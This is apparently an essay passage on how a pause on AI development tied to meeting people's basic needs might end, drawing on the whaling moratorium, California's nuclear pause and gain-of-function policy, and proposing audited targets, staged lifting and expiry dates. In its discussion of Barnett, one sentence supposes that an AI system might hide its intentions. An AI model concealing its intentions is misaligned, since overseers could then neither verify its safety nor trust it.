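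California's 1976 pause on new nuclear plants remains in force. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 orders an assessment of new plants (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026) but does not allow anyone to build one. The Sierra Club counts half a dozen failed bills over the past twenty years that tried to get around the 1976 law. The club is celebrating the law's anniversary, so at least some of the law's defenders are content to keep waiting.

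New Jersey repealed a similar rule in 2026, becoming the sixth state in a decade to drop its nuclear moratorium completely, Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. It did so even though the country still has no permanent site for nuclear waste. If the public loses patience with an AI pause, a legislature could end it in the same way, with people's basic needs still unmet.

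### A whaling ban due for review by 1990

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of member governments, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the IWC promised a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which it would consider other limits.

Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, presents Japan's case that the moratorium was never meant to be permanent. In 1981 Britain's delegation said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and in 1982 Spain's delegate called the measure a temporary interruption. The rule's wording is temporary, as Morishita says, but it obliges governments only to *consider* new catch limits, so they could study the evidence, keep the limit at zero and still comply.

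The scientific work succeeded, though it took longer than planned. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* describes how the commission's scientists spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission accepted. The governments had also agreed that an inspection scheme must be in place before whaling resumed. From 1994 they argued about who would pay for it, how many observers to put on ships, and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed a three-quarters majority but got 23 votes in favor, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. A year later, the working group reported an impasse.

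The moratorium on commercial whaling continued even as some whale populations grew, partly because many governments had come to oppose whaling for reasons that had little to do with numbers. Morishita cites the IWC's finding that humpbacks were increasing by about 10% a year in several areas. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have let whaling countries hunt openly for ten years in return for catching far fewer whales. It failed, and Morishita partly blames campaigners who treated any agreement to allow whaling as the end of the moratorium.

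Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway and Iceland also hunt whales, Digital Journal reports. The remaining members have shown little interest in following them. In 2024 they passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The latest attempt to reopen the question, a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda, was dropped on the last day of the October meeting, 36 years after the deadline for the review (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

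### Who controlled the condition

| Pause | Condition | Who could meet it | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards assessed, safeguards agreed | The scientists who had stopped | 7 months | Condition met |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A policy for choosing experiments | The government that imposed the pause | 3 years, 2 months | Condition met |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | Approved and demonstrated waste disposal | The federal government | 50 years so far | Still in force |
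| Commercial whaling, from 1986 | A scientific review, then an inspection scheme | Three-quarters of the governments voting | 40 years so far | Still in force, but three countries hunt |

All four cases fit the rule that a pause ends when whoever controls its condition wants the work to resume. In the recombinant DNA moratorium, Berg's colleagues could meet the condition themselves and wanted to get back to their experiments. In the gain-of-function pause, officials controlled the condition, and the pause ended when they acted. The pauses on whaling and on new reactors in California continue. Most IWC members don't want more whaling, and federal officials don't risk their jobs if California has too few reactors.

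Four cases can't establish such a rule. If two of the four pauses had ended for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in six chance that they were the two whose conditions depended on people willing to meet them. The pauses also differed in other ways. Storing waste safely for thousands of years is harder than writing laboratory rules, and the biologists had stopped only some experiments, not a whole industry. The four cases are also famous and had fairly clear conditions. A pause that ended quietly after a few weeks, or collapsed before anyone took it seriously, would be less likely to appear in a list like this.

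The looser rule still suggests a problem for an AI pause tied to basic needs. AI companies can donate money and lobby for benefits, but they can't enact a basic income or run clinics in South Sudan. If the condition is income support for displaced workers in one country, the legislature that imposed the pause can meet it, much as the American government could finish its own review policy. A social protection floor in every country would depend on many governments, some of which may not care whether American companies resume training models.

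Whaling also shows how linking a condition to a pause can make the condition harder to meet. When the IWC's chair proposed an inspection scheme in 2004, some governments objected to connecting it with the end of the moratorium. A government that wants no whaling at all has little reason to help finish a scheme that would let whaling resume. Similarly, a legislator who wanted AI stopped forever would have a reason to vote against feeding people, because feeding them would end the pause. Aid for poor people would then lose a vote it might otherwise have had, and the pause would fail test 2 (pausing must not prevent the condition from coming true).

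### Barnett's indefinite pause

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary AI pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. His example was Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It never restarted any of them and closed its last reactors in 2023.

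Barnett expects much the same with AI, for several reasons. An AI system might hide its intentions, so a developer could never strictly prove it safe. The longer a pause lasted, the more lawmakers would fear the sudden jump in capability when it ended. People with other motives, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might also fight to keep the pause.

A condition about basic needs partly avoids the problem of proof, because officials can count payments more easily than they can determine an AI's intentions, but it doesn't address the sudden jump. Barnett's worry about workers also fully applies, since the purpose of this kind of pause is to protect their livelihoods. Many of them would presumably still fear for their jobs after payments began.

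Barnett also thinks that a long pause would need something like a global police state, because training a dangerous model would keep getting cheaper. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the same debate, recommends his essay and warns that a global government able to enforce a pause could bring "permanent tyranny". One commenter replied to Barnett that countries would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarianism. If so, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to end in tyranny. Barnett lists the 1958 halt to nuclear testing among the pauses that became bans, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and both superpowers tested heavily before they signed a partial ban in 1963.

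Some supporters want an open-ended pause. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, wants strong restrictions on dangerous AI to last indefinitely, with exceptions for particular kinds of system once experts conclude that they are safe. Another supporter uses "pause" to mean an indefinite worldwide halt. A third compares AI to a house fire, which people should put out before discussing whether to use the stove again. *Pause For Thought* reports some agreement in the debate that smaller models could continue during such a halt, perhaps under a regulator like the one for medicines.

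This position makes sense for someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone, but it fits poorly with a promise that work will resume once people are fed and housed. A legislator who voted for the pause because of that promise would have good reason to feel cheated if its sponsors then added conditions. The fire comparison also overlooks that a homeowner can decide alone to relight a stove, whereas lifting a pause may take a majority vote, or three-quarters in the IWC.

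### Conditions met only on paper

A pause can also end too early. The gain-of-function pause ended once the review framework existed, before anyone knew how well it would work. Reviewers examined only a few projects under it, and in 2023 the government's advisers said its definition of risky research was too narrow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, to last at least until a stricter policy was ready.

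Officials can also treat a condition as met by predicting that it will be met later. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, expressed confidence that a permanent waste site would open by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it changed this to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and in 2010 to "when necessary". A federal court rejected that last version in 2012. California's law doesn't allow a prediction to suffice, because it requires disposal to be demonstrated. That requirement is also a large part of why the state's pause has lasted 50 years.

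Relabeling is another way to get around a pause. After the whaling moratorium took effect, Japan went on killing hundreds of whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. A legislature could similarly claim to have met basic needs by passing a benefit without funding it, lowering the poverty line, or counting a family as secure because it receives one small allowance. AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake, which would give them reason to lobby for weaker definitions.

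### Designing the exit

A numerical target makes it harder for supporters to add demands and for governments to claim success early. For example, if a pause depends on income support for displaced workers, the law could require that 95% of eligible people receive their first payment within 30 days of applying, for four quarters in a row, with funding already committed for ten years. The target should measure money received rather than laws passed. The law should also define who is eligible, because officials could otherwise reach 95% by rejecting difficult applicants.

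Somebody independent then has to check the figures. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whose head serves a single 15-year term. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the head of the office to trigger automatic budget cuts, ruling that Congress can't give executive power to someone it can remove. A certificate from the auditor therefore probably couldn't lift a pause by itself. A certificate from an executive agency could, but the agency's head may be easy to fire. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures.

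In one workable arrangement, the auditor would publish a finding by a set date, and a department would have to act on it within, say, 60 days or explain itself in court. Either side could sue if the finding ignored the evidence. The auditor should answer only a factual question, such as how many people were paid on time. If it instead had to determine whether everyone was "secure", it would be deciding how much security people deserve, which is a job for elected politicians. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act leaves the whole decision with Congress, so any audit under it would be only advisory.

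A review date forces people to reconsider a pause, but as whaling shows, the outcome depends on what happens if the reviewers can't agree. In 2005 the whaling moratorium needed no votes to continue, so the 29 governments that opposed Japan's proposal to lift it, out of 52 that voted yes or no, easily kept it. If the moratorium had lapsed unless three-quarters voted to renew it, renewal would have needed 39 votes, and the same 29 would have lost. Some governments might have voted differently on renewal alone, because Japan's proposal covered more than lifting the moratorium. Requiring a simple majority for renewal would give neither side such an advantage.

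Lifting a pause in stages makes each decision less frightening. The Asilomar scientists based their stages on risk, and the IWC's 2004 plan would have confined commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. An AI law could raise the limit on training runs a little when 50% of eligible workers were being paid on time, and again at 75% and 95%. Companies would then gain something from early progress, and officials could halt the increases at any stage if the payments stopped, but they could not undo what companies had already learned. The stages would also need separate safety checks, because paying benefits on time does not make a larger model less dangerous.

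An expiry date is the surest protection against an endless pause, but it can end the pause with nobody provided for. Suppose again that the condition has a 10% chance of being met each year. With no expiry date, the pause lasts ten years on average. If it must end after *n* years, the chance that it expires with the condition unmet is 0.9ⁿ, and its average length is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

| Expiry date | Average length of the pause | Chance it ends with the condition unmet |
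|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.1 years | 59% |
| 10 years | 6.5 years | 35% |
| 20 years | 8.8 years | 12% |
| None | 10 years | None, unless someone repeals or breaks it |

The expiry date could lead AI companies that disliked the condition to lobby against the benefits and wait for the pause to run out, but it might also push a legislature that wanted the benefits to act faster. To discourage waiting, lawmakers could include a tax on automated jobs that starts automatically if the pause expires with the target unmet and pays for the missing support. But a legislature able to pass that tax could have passed it at the start, without the pause.
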